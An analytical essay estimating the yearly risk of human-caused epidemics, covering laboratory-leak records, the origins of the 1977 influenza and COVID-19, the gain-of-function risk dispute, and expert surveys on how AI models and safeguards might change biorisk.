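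Watching 1,000 districts separately causes many more false alarms. Each district has about a 0.5% chance of reaching 12 cases in an ordinary week, so the agency would get roughly 280 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to 15 cases would cut that to about 12 a year, but the agency would miss more real events. If a release caused eight extra cases in one district, it would set off an alarm about 73% of the time with a threshold of 12 and about 24% with a threshold of 15.

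An alarm also shows only that something unusual has happened. The 751 cases in a small Oregon town were impossible to overlook, but officials still got the cause wrong. Dhawan and colleagues tried to identify features that might point to a laboratory origin, such as an unusual strain, an odd location or earlier safety problems. They chose seven outbreaks that they considered laboratory-associated and found 13 to 19 such features in each. But they didn't examine natural outbreaks for comparison, so their results don't show how often the same features would lead to a false accusation. They say their criteria can generate hypotheses but cannot establish an origin.

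### The yearly rate of large human-caused epidemics

Accidental releases are fairly common. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 29 caused deaths. Nearly all were small. Sverdlovsk and Oregon were too small to affect an estimate of how often people cause epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths. The only serious candidates for such an epidemic since about 1950 are the 1977 influenza and COVID-19.

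The simplest estimate divides the number of events by the number of years. With no events it gives a rate of zero, which is too confident. A common correction adds half an event:

*yearly rate = (k + 0.5) / 75*

Here *k* is the number of events in 75 years. The half comes from the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption for when little is known about a rate. The formula is the average of a wide range of possible rates, with more weight given to those that fit the record. The half has a large effect with so few events, but it would hardly matter if there had been 20.

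| Human-caused epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths | Calculation | Yearly rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 / 75 | 0.7% | almost 0 to 3.3% |
| 1 | 1.5 / 75 | 2.0% | 0.1% to 6.2% |
| 2 | 2.5 / 75 | 3.3% | 0.6% to 8.6% |

Reclassifying one epidemic triples the estimate, and reclassifying both raises it fivefold. Even the lowest estimate is more than twice the 0.3% that the median expert gave for the same risk without further help from AI. But the intervals overlap heavily, so the record is consistent with a wide range of rates whichever count is right.

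The three estimates also depend on the period chosen. With 50 years instead of 75, they would be 1%, 3% and 5%. A period of 45 years would leave out the 1977 influenza.

### Does the 1977 influenza count?

The 1977 epidemic belongs on the list only if humans caused it and it killed at least 100,000 people. The evidence for a human cause is good, although no government has confirmed one. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* concludes that a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial is most likely, while *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* calls such theories unconfirmed.

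The death toll is the weaker part of the case. Rozo and Gronvall cite a death rate of about 5 per 100,000 people, slightly below the 6 per 100,000 of a typical influenza season. The rate comes from US death records and would mean 210,000 deaths if applied to the world's population of about 4.2 billion.

That estimate could be too high, because another influenza virus, H3N2, was also circulating. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the returning H1N1 virus caused mild illness in the young, while excess deaths occurred mostly among older people, many of whom were immune to it. H3N2 may therefore have caused many of the deaths. If H1N1 caused fewer than about half of them, its toll was below 100,000.

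The estimate could also be too low, because death rates were probably higher in poorer countries than in the United States. The often-repeated figure of about 700,000 deaths worldwide would require a death rate more than three times the American one. Dhawan and colleagues say only that global estimates vary widely. A toll above 100,000 seems more likely than not, but the evidence is much weaker than for the 2009 pandemic.

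### Where COVID-19 came from

COVID-19 killed far more than 100,000 people, so whether it belongs on the list depends only on its origin. The main hypotheses are that the virus passed to people from animals, probably through the wildlife trade, and that it escaped during research in Wuhan, the Chinese city with the first known cases.

The Huanan seafood market in Wuhan is central to the case for an animal origin. Researchers found traces of the virus there, including at stalls that sold wild animals, but the samples cannot show whether infected animals or infected customers left the traces. Several early patients also had no known contact with the market. Despite extensive sampling, nobody has definitively identified an animal that carried the virus to people.

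The case for a laboratory origin depends heavily on where the outbreak began. Wuhan has two major coronavirus research centres, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied relatives of the SARS virus. Their presence makes an accident possible but doesn't show that either had the virus before the pandemic.

WHO's first missions considered a laboratory origin highly improbable. According to Dhawan and colleagues, its Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens later found that spread from animals has the most support, but could not exclude a laboratory incident because it never received all the information it had asked for.

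US intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origin of COVID-19. In a public report in June 2023, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure, while the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident. The CIA was undecided then, but in January 2025 it favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence.

In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, took a much firmer position. A statement in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) describes coronavirus research at the Wuhan institute as "now widely viewed as the source of the unintentional lab leak". The evidence released with it doesn't justify that certainty. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) lists emails and older papers, including a May 2020 assessment from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to U.S. Right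 to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, the assessment argued that the institute had the capabilities and research activities needed for a laboratory origin. That is much weaker evidence than a record of an accident would be.

Secret files may contain more evidence about the origin of COVID-19. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that sued for the intelligence assessments, received copies with large parts blacked out. Kamb (2026) reported for the group in November, in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, that a retired CIA officer disputed ODNI's claim that it could not release more. The officer said the reports would still be readable with sensitive details removed. The origin is still unresolved, and official statements have changed more than the public evidence.

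### Counting an uncertain event

An analyst who is unsure whether *k* is 0, 1 or 2 can count each uncertain epidemic as a fraction of an event, equal to the probability that it belongs on the list. Suppose the 1977 influenza has a 90% chance of being human-caused and a 70% chance of having killed at least 100,000 people. It counts as 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of an event. If COVID-19 has a 10% chance of a laboratory origin, the yearly rate is (0.63 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 75, or 1.6%. If the chance is 90%, the rate is 2.7%. The estimates of two people who disagreed this much about COVID-19 would therefore differ by a factor of less than two, provided they agreed about everything else.

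Reclassifying COVID-19 as human-caused would also lower the natural baseline. By the same formula, the two respiratory pandemics that killed at least 10 million people between 1918 and 2024 give a natural rate of 2.5 / 107, or 2.3% a year. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, that rate falls to 1.4%. Anyone who added COVID-19 to the human-caused list without removing it from the natural one would count it twice.

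None of these rates is a good baseline for deliberate attacks. If the 1977 influenza and COVID-19 were human-caused, both were probably accidents, and an AI system that helps attackers wouldn't necessarily make accidents more likely. No known deliberate epidemic has killed 100,000 people, so the formula gives 0.7% a year for attacks even if both epidemics began with accidents. If AI multiplied the risk of an attack by five, it would add about 2.7 percentage points a year to that rate. An analyst who started from the 3.3% rate, which includes both suspected accidents, would estimate an increase of 13 points.

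## The gain-of-function dispute: risk estimates measured against natural influenza

Human-caused epidemics are too rare to show how risky any particular kind of research is. In 2014 and 2015, scientists arguing about influenza experiments instead estimated the risk by multiplying the chance of a laboratory accident by the chance that it would start a pandemic and by the number of deaths the pandemic would cause. The two main estimates of the chance of a pandemic differed by a factor of about 40 million.

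"Gain of function" can mean any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022), and such changes often happen naturally. The dispute concerned the small part of gain-of-function research that was expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals. Supporters hoped this work would help develop vaccines and drugs and detect dangerous natural viruses, while critics feared an accident or misuse. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for these experiments while it reviewed the risks. The pause did not cover tests on natural strains unless researchers expected the tests to make the strains more dangerous.

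### From four infections to 1.4 million expected deaths

Two supporters of the pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, published a calculation that they called illustrative:

*expected deaths per laboratory-year = infections per laboratory-year × chance that an infection spreads worldwide × deaths in the resulting pandemic*

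US records for 2004 to 2010 showed four accidental infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels. They also showed 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous pathogens, where a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year. This gives an infection rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year. The true rate for level 3 was probably higher, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include work at other levels. Government laboratories that recorded working hours had three infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

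Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infection would spread worldwide at 5% to 60%, the range from simple models. A detailed simulation had given 10% to 20%. Multiplying their range by the 0.2% infection rate gives a chance of about 0.01% to 0.1% that a laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a laboratory strain would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past influenza pandemics did, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The 60% is the death rate among people known to have caught H5N1 bird influenza, and the 1% represents a much weakened version. With 7 billion people, these inputs give 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The paper prints 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the 2 million looks like an error, since only 17 million fits the final result of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

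The number of infections in this estimate therefore comes from natural pandemics, but not the death rate. Even its mildest pandemic would kill as many people as the lowest estimate of the 1918 death toll. If a pandemic instead killed 284,400 people, Dawood and colleagues' estimate for 2009, the result would be 28 to 284 expected deaths per laboratory-year. If it killed 43 million, the average for a severe pandemic in Fan and colleagues' model, the result would be 4,300 to 43,000.

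### Once in 33 billion years

The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had carried out some of the disputed experiments, objected in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that average accident rates ignored the precautions at laboratories like his. He started from the same US records, lowered the estimated risk step by step, and concluded that an infection would spread beyond the infected worker far less often than once in 33 billion years.

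The table breaks down the difference between the two estimates. The objections come from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

| Fouchier's step | Reduces risk by a factor of | His support | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses | 4 | None of the four infections involved a virus | The laboratory-years still include work on bacteria |
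| Calculate per worker, for a team of 10 | 3.4 | The average US laboratory had 34 approved workers | Approved workers spend very different amounts of time in the laboratory |
| Better equipment and training | 10 | Assumption | "Arbitrary" |
| Vaccination | 3 | Studies of ordinary influenza vaccines | The US infection rate already reflects vaccination for many pathogens |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Clinical studies | Someone has to notice the exposure |
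| Treated workers give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some clinical evidence | 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantine | 100 | Contacts fall from about 100 to one or none | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| The virus spreads less well in people | 2 | Animal experiments | Future strains may differ |

The three largest factors, 10, 100 and 100, together contribute a factor of 100,000 to the 40-million-fold difference. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how much each precaution helped, but he considered his figures conservative. He was probably right that his laboratory was safer than average, but he had little evidence of how much safer.

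Fouchier was also too optimistic in treating zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years as a rate below 1 in 2,044. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that when no infections occur in *n* years, the 95% confidence interval for the annual rate runs from zero to about 3/*n*. The upper limit here is about 0.15%, not much below their own estimate of 0.2%. The correct limit would be higher still, because only some of those laboratory-years involved viruses at biosafety level 3.

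The same problem affects the evidence on spread. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, US laboratories at all levels reported 11 infections between 2004 and 2010, and none spread to another person. Even if all 11 had involved equally contagious pathogens, that record would be compatible with a roughly 25% chance of spread from each infection. None of the infections was viral, so the record is even weaker evidence about influenza.

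Multiplying the steps together also assumes that each precaution works whether or not the others have failed. But antiviral treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If workers missed one infection in ten, and those infections spread as easily as they would without precautions, the two factors of 100 would reduce the overall chance of spread about tenfold instead of 10,000-fold.

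Missed exposures are a realistic concern. In three incidents in 2014, staff at the CDC sent dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they thought it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. Precautions in the original laboratory could not protect people who handled the material elsewhere. Although Fouchier later replied that none of these incidents had caused an infection, they show how an exposure can bypass the protections in his calculation.

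Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued that an extremely low risk estimate has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. If there is one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier's model is wrong and the true risk of a pandemic is 0.01% per laboratory-year, that possibility alone would raise the overall risk to 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year.

Neither side had good data on the number of deaths. Fouchier called the assumed infection and death rates unrealistic, partly because doctors miss mild cases of bird influenza, but he gave no figures of his own. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that there was little evidence that doctors had missed many cases. They also saw a tension in his argument, because if results in animals are a poor guide to how a virus would behave in people, the experiments are less dangerous but also less useful for predicting pandemics.

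### Klotz's 14 deaths a year

Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation tested whether Fouchier's low infection rate was enough to make the work safe. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, accepted that rate, one infection per million laboratory-years, and applied it to 30 laboratories working for 10 years:

*chance of at least one infection = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰ = 0.03%*

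Klotz then assumed a 10% chance that an infection would lead to a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did. The result was 4,200 expected deaths over 300 laboratory-years, or 14 per laboratory-year. With the US infection rate of 0.2%, the same method gives about 21,000 per laboratory-year.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Klotz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Below 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
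| Chance that an infection spreads | 5–60% | Below 0.00025–0.003% | 10% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million–1.6 billion | Not given | 140 million |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000–1.4 million | Not given | 14 |

Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, objected to three of Klotz's inputs. He said that just over a handful of laboratories did this work, that Klotz had not justified the 10%, and that 140 million deaths was far more than any documented influenza pandemic had caused. He conceded that his factor of 10 for better equipment and training needed more analysis, that vaccines did not exist for some of the viruses, and that safety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus.

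Klotz's estimate of 14 deaths is for one laboratory, so the number of laboratories affects only the total risk. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) reports 14 laboratories in 2017, which is between the two sides' figures. The chance of spread matters far more. Using Fouchier's highest value for it, 0.003%, reduces Klotz's result from 14 expected deaths per laboratory-year to 0.004, or one death in about 240 years.

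Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with 14 expected deaths a year. Fouchier compared the laboratory risk with the natural one. Influenza pandemics had emerged naturally about every 30 years, so he thought the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. This is true of a single laboratory even on his critics' figure of 0.1% a year, which is about a thirtieth of the natural rate. But 30 laboratories at that level of risk would together nearly match the natural rate. The natural risk also doesn't affect estimates of the deaths the experiments would add, because it exists with or without them.

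### Gryphon Scientific reports the change in risk

The US National Institutes of Health paid Gryphon Scientific, a policy analysis firm, $1.1 million for an independent assessment. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reported that the draft, released in December 2015, was 1,001 pages long. The draft covered accidents, deliberate acts against laboratories, misuse of published research, and benefits.

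Gryphon's model of accidents also multiplied the chance of infection, the chance of wider spread and the consequences. But the aim was to measure how much modifying a virus changes the risk, as Gryphon's lead investigator explained to the government's biosecurity advisers in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016). The baseline was laboratory work with unmodified strains, not the number of deaths from natural influenza.

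Gryphon chose this approach because it found very little data on how often people make mistakes in biology laboratories, and it had to borrow figures from other industries. In a second presentation, Casagrande said that this had prevented a rigorous estimate of absolute risk, but that relative risk "cancelled out" much of the uncertainty. To see how, let *a* be the unknown chance of an infection, *s* the chance that it spreads widely, and *d* the deaths if it does. If a modification triples *s* and multiplies *d* by ten, then:

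*relative risk = (a × 3s × 10d) / (a × s × d) = 30*

The relative risk is 30 whether workers become infected once in 100 years or once in 100,000. Casagrande gave a similar example, in which the chance of escape rose two- to threefold and deaths rose tenfold, making the risk 20 to 30 times as high.

The infection rate cancels only if it is the same for both strains. It should be the same if people handle both strains in the same way, since a worker is as likely to spill one as the other, but not if a laboratory takes more care with the modified strain. Gryphon could estimate some of these differences fairly precisely. It estimated that work with pandemic influenza at biosafety level 3 had about a tenth (range 7% to 15%) of the infection risk of work with seasonal influenza at level 2. Casagrande concluded that moving modified seasonal strains to level 3 might offset the increase in risk.

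Comparing the modified virus with natural influenza does not remove uncertainty about the modified virus itself. Casagrande considered it impossible to predict effects in human populations from results in animals or cells. Gryphon's ratios therefore estimate how much the risk would change if a modification had a given effect in people, but they do not establish whether it would have that effect.

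Gryphon's ratios, like any others, also don't show the size of the original risk, so a thirtyfold increase could add a fraction of a death a year or thousands.

Casagrande noted that nobody knew whether a seasonal influenza epidemic started by a laboratory accident would add to the usual death toll or replace part of it. If it mostly infected people who would otherwise have caught another strain that winter, the accident could add almost no harm, even if the epidemic killed many people. Estimates for seasonal influenza therefore depend directly on the natural disease burden, because the accident changes it.

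The ratios also depend on the reference strain. Gryphon's draft summaries compared modified viruses with one historical pandemic strain, partly because few people were proposing to stop research on it, so its risk seemed a reasonable "maximum allowable risk". Gryphon then lowered its estimate of that strain's risk to account for immunity in the present population and added other comparators. The same modified virus could then look more or less dangerous depending on the comparator.

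### The absolute numbers return

Gryphon's draft did include a rough absolute estimate, which Klotz (2015) quotes in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*. The firm knew of no accidental infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of which studied seasonal influenza. It calculated that if three had gone unreported, accidents might cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

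Klotz used Gryphon's figures to calculate 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year for modified bird influenza. This is close to Klotz's earlier result of 14 only by coincidence. The new calculation used an infection rate 45 times as high, a chance of spread 1/25 as high and about a third fewer deaths in a pandemic. The 0.4% chance of spread came from Gryphon's model of seasonal influenza, to which many people are partly immune, so it may not apply to a new virus.

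Other researchers also needed absolute figures. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) took from Gryphon's work a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that a US accident would cause a pandemic. It doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied the result by four to cover the rest of the world, which gave 0.016% to 0.8%. Combined with the 4 to 80 million deaths it cites from Gryphon for outbreaks of unmodified influenza, that range implies 640 to 640,000 expected deaths a year, a thousandfold uncertainty that the ratios had avoided.

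Casagrande acknowledged that without an agreed limit on risk, neither relative nor absolute figures could settle whether an experiment was worth doing. He thought much of the dispute came from disagreement about the "baseline acceptable risk". Suppose a government allowed at most one expected death per laboratory-year. An experiment that multiplied the risk by 30 would pass if work on the natural strain caused 0.01 expected deaths per laboratory-year, and fail if it caused 0.1. To know which figure was right, the government would need the accident rate, which is uncertain.

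A ratio can still justify extra precautions for a modified virus, or for an AI system that makes attackers more likely to succeed. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, officials need an estimate of expected deaths and a limit to compare it with. In *High Risk Research* (January 2026), the US Government Accountability Office was still urging the health department to publish more about how it assesses the risks of this research.

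## The 2025 expert survey: the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with and without AI

Accident records cannot provide an absolute estimate of the risk from AI, because no known epidemic has involved AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict uncertain events, asked experts for estimates instead. Bridget Williams, Luca Righetti and eleven co-authors published the results in July 2025 in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the source of the 0.3% and 1.5% quoted earlier.

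### Who answered, and what they forecast

The researchers asked 46 experts and 22 generalists to estimate the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how that estimate would change in 13 scenarios in which AI models reached particular abilities, and how much safeguards would lower the risk again. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME.

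The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and a consortium of engineering biologists. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only. The generalists were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

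| Scenario | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on sales of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Some of the other abilities raised the forecast by a similar amount. FRI describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts', which is slightly surprising given its 2022 forecasting tournament. In that tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, found that the superforecasters also generally gave lower figures than experts for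 biological catastrophes, except those from natural pathogens.

FRI's follow-up survey defines "human-caused" to include both accidental and intentional releases, and the 2025 question presumably meant the same. If half of the 0.3% came from laboratory accidents and AI did not change that half, the fivefold increase in total risk would mean a ninefold increase in the risk of an attack, from 0.15% to 1.35%.

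### The safeguards

In the safeguard scenario, companies keep their most capable models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Major economies also require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. In July 2025, TIME reported that the law did not yet require these sellers to screen what they made.

The 0.4% applies to the influenza scenario, although it appears beside the 1.5% in the study's abstract. In that scenario, AI raises the risk by 0.95 percentage points and the safeguards lower it by 0.85 percentage points.

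Screening also hinders attackers who don't use AI, so it would lower the 0.3% as well, and the remaining 0.1 points therefore understates the risk that AI still adds. If screening alone cut the 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would still add 0.2 points with all the safeguards in place. The experts also assumed that the measures were in force, so their estimates don't account for the chance that governments fail to adopt them or enforce them poorly.

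### A condition that came true early

The virology test condition was met within months. FRI worked with SecureBio, a pandemic prevention non-profit, to measure how well teams of virologists did on the test. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* adds that AI has probably met another condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

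Nobody has shown that AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The novice trial described earlier, which used models from mid-2025, found no significant advantage from AI even on simpler tasks.

TIME's headline was that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. That goes further than the survey does. FRI asked respondents to imagine that AI reached each ability in the first quarter of 2026. Someone who thought this was at least five years away would probably have pictured a world in which AI had advanced much faster than expected in many other ways, so part of the 1.5% may be the risk from those other advances. The order of the forecasts points the same way, because a high score on a written test should hardly be more dangerous than millions of people who can make a live virus. (With only 46 experts, the gap between 1.5% and 1.25% could also be noise.)

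### From percentages to deaths

The next table converts the forecasts into expected deaths, assuming that AI changes the chance of an epidemic but not its size. It uses four possible death tolls: the survey's cut-off, Dawood and colleagues' estimate for the 2009 influenza, the central figure in Righetti's separate model of lone attackers, and WHO's 2022 estimate for the first two years of COVID-19.

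| Deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths a year at 0.3% | At 1.5% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| 284,400 | 850 | 4,270 | 3,410 |
| 2.5 million | 7,500 | 37,500 | 30,000 |
| 14.83 million | 44,500 | 222,000 | 178,000 |

The survey counts only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so if the medians are right, AI adds at least 1,200 deaths a year on average. The estimate is about 50 times higher if the epidemic is modeled on COVID-19 rather than the 2009 influenza, a much larger difference than the roughly fivefold increase in probability that the experts attributed to AI.

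### What the 0.3% is a baseline for

The 0.3% is easy to mistake for the risk in a world without AI. It is an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it already includes whatever help from AI each expert expected attackers to have by then. For any one forecaster, the answers should satisfy:

*overall risk = q × risk if AI reaches the ability + (1 − q) × risk if it does not*

Here *q* is the chance that AI reaches the ability in time. If the overall risk is 0.3%, the risk if AI reaches the ability is 1.5%, and *q* is 10%, then the risk if it does not is 0.17%. The risk with the ability is then nine times the risk without it, compared with five times the overall risk, although the difference grows only from 1.2 to 1.33 percentage points. If *q* is 20%, the first term alone equals 0.3%, so the risk without the ability would have to be zero. A forecaster who held both median views must have thought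 the chance was below 20%, which fits the experts' belief that the ability would arrive after 2030. The medians may come from different people, so they need not fit the formula together.

The yearly rates calculated earlier from past outbreaks were all above the experts' figure of 0.3%. At 0.3%, a 75-year period would have about an 80% chance of no human-caused epidemics of this size, an 18% chance of exactly one, and a 2% chance of two or more. The experts' figure therefore fits a record with no such epidemics, and it is still plausible if the 1977 influenza counts as one. It is hard to defend if COVID-19 counts too, unless laboratories have become much safer since.

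Forecasts from the 2022 tournament are harder to reconcile with the survey. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts them into yearly risks of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. For genetically engineered pathogens, the yearly risk implied by the subject experts' forecasts nearly doubles after 2030, rising by 0.17 percentage points, so it must start at about 0.2%.

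If both groups were right, roughly two-thirds of human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people would go on to kill 80 million. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations of natural pandemics, only about one in eight of those that kill a million people go on to kill 80 million. An engineered virus might be worse than a natural one, but probably not by enough to explain the difference, so at least one group's figure is likely to be far from correct. The 2022 figure is more doubtful, because few biorisk experts took part in the tournament and the organisers recruited some of those experts because they worked on existential risk.

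### What a median conceals

FRI published 95% confidence intervals for the medians in the 2025 survey. These show how much a median might change with a different sample of experts. The experts' individual estimates differed from one another by much more.

A newer FRI survey shows the disagreement more clearly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents answered 0.005% or less (at that yearly rate, at most one such outbreak in 20,000 years) and a quarter answered 1% or more (at least one a century).

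Someone estimating risk who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because expected deaths are an average over all the possibilities. The quartiles imply a mean of at least 0.33% but set no useful upper limit. If the top quarter of respondents averaged 5%, the mean would be at least 1.3%, more than four times the median. But a few careless answers can dominate the mean while barely affecting the median.

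Medians can also mislead about change. Suppose a survey has three experts:

| | Risk without the ability | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| Second expert | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Third expert | 2% | 2% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Mean | 0.77% | 1.27% |

In this example, the median rises fivefold, as it did in the FRI survey, even though two of the three experts think AI makes no difference and the third thinks it multiplies the risk by 150. The real answers were surely less extreme, but a fivefold rise in the median still doesn't show that a typical expert expected the risk to rise fivefold.

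### Are people better at ratios than at levels?

The fivefold ratio is arguably more trustworthy than the 0.3%, because someone who overestimates every probability tenfold will still get the ratio between two of them right. The unknown accident rate cancelled out of Gryphon's comparisons in much the same way.

Parry and colleagues collected some evidence on this by asking their respondents to predict the results of the novice trial before they were known.

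| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All respondents' median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate for both success rates but the most accurate for the ratio between them. All three groups' predicted ratios lie inside the trial's 95% interval, 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial cannot show that any of them was wrong. This slightly favours using predicted ratios over predicted success rates, although the groups were small and the differences between them are noisy.

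For epidemics, the evidence suggests the opposite. FRI first heard about the trial in August 2025, so these respondents made their forecasts after AI had passed the virology test. Their question was also slightly broader than the earlier one because it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. If the experts' conditional forecast had correctly predicted how people would see the risk once AI passed the test, the new median would have been near 1.5%, but it was 0.3%. The respondents were a different group, some may not have heard about the test result, and others may have been counting on companies' safeguards. Even so, the median stayed the same between the two surveys instead of rising fivefold.

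Forecasts about practical skill agree more closely. When respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in which half of the novices with AI succeeded, their median forecast for an outbreak was 1.3%. That is close to the 1.25% that the earlier experts gave if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. When respondents imagined that AI raised success from 5% to 25%, the forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold rise in success roughly doubled the forecast risk. They answered as if only a third of the original risk came from people whom AI would make five times as likely to succeed, and the rest came from sources that AI would not change, such as accidents and skilled attackers.

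Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts could be far too low, as the forecasts for the virology test were.

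FRI also told TIME that it planned to question the original experts again. Their new answers would be the most direct test of the fivefold ratio, because they would show whether the people who predicted the increase now believe it has happened.

### Can anyone forecast an event this rare?

Some of the strongest reasons for doubt come from researchers who worked on the survey. Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote it, ran the research programme that made superforecasters famous. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the programme existed to help intelligence analysts, needed questions with quick answers, and never aimed to estimate extreme risks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that tournaments suit such risks badly because forecasters wait a long time for feedback and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. A superforecaster's record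 on elections and wars is therefore limited evidence that they can tell a 0.3% risk from a 0.03% risk.

Waiting to see whether epidemics occur will not quickly show which estimate is right either. It would take about 200 years without an epidemic to rule out a yearly risk of 1.5% with 95% confidence. An epidemic in 2028 would favour 1.5% over 0.3% by five to one, which is useful evidence but far from proof. Older forecasts have the same weakness. Righetti cites a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years, a forecast that could not have been proved wrong whether or not an attack happened.

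People also tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, according to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022). If the experts did so, the true baseline is below 0.3%, but the historical record suggests it is higher. The wording of a question can also affect the answers. In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an FRI employee said the staff were surprised by how much the public's answers changed when a survey asked for odds instead of probabilities. The employee thought experts and superforecasters were less susceptible to this effect.

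Argument does not reliably bring forecasters together either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. Answers in the 2026 survey did converge after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The new data may have persuaded them, or they may have moved towards the group.

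The case for asking experts anyway is that a government deciding how strictly to regulate DNA sales has to assume something about the risk, even if nobody puts a number on it. Research led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers found that geopolitical forecasts lose accuracy when words or a few broad categories replace numbers. One of her co-authors told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precise numbers were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Nobody could have found the conflict between the 2022 and 2025 forecasts if both groups had answered "unlikely".

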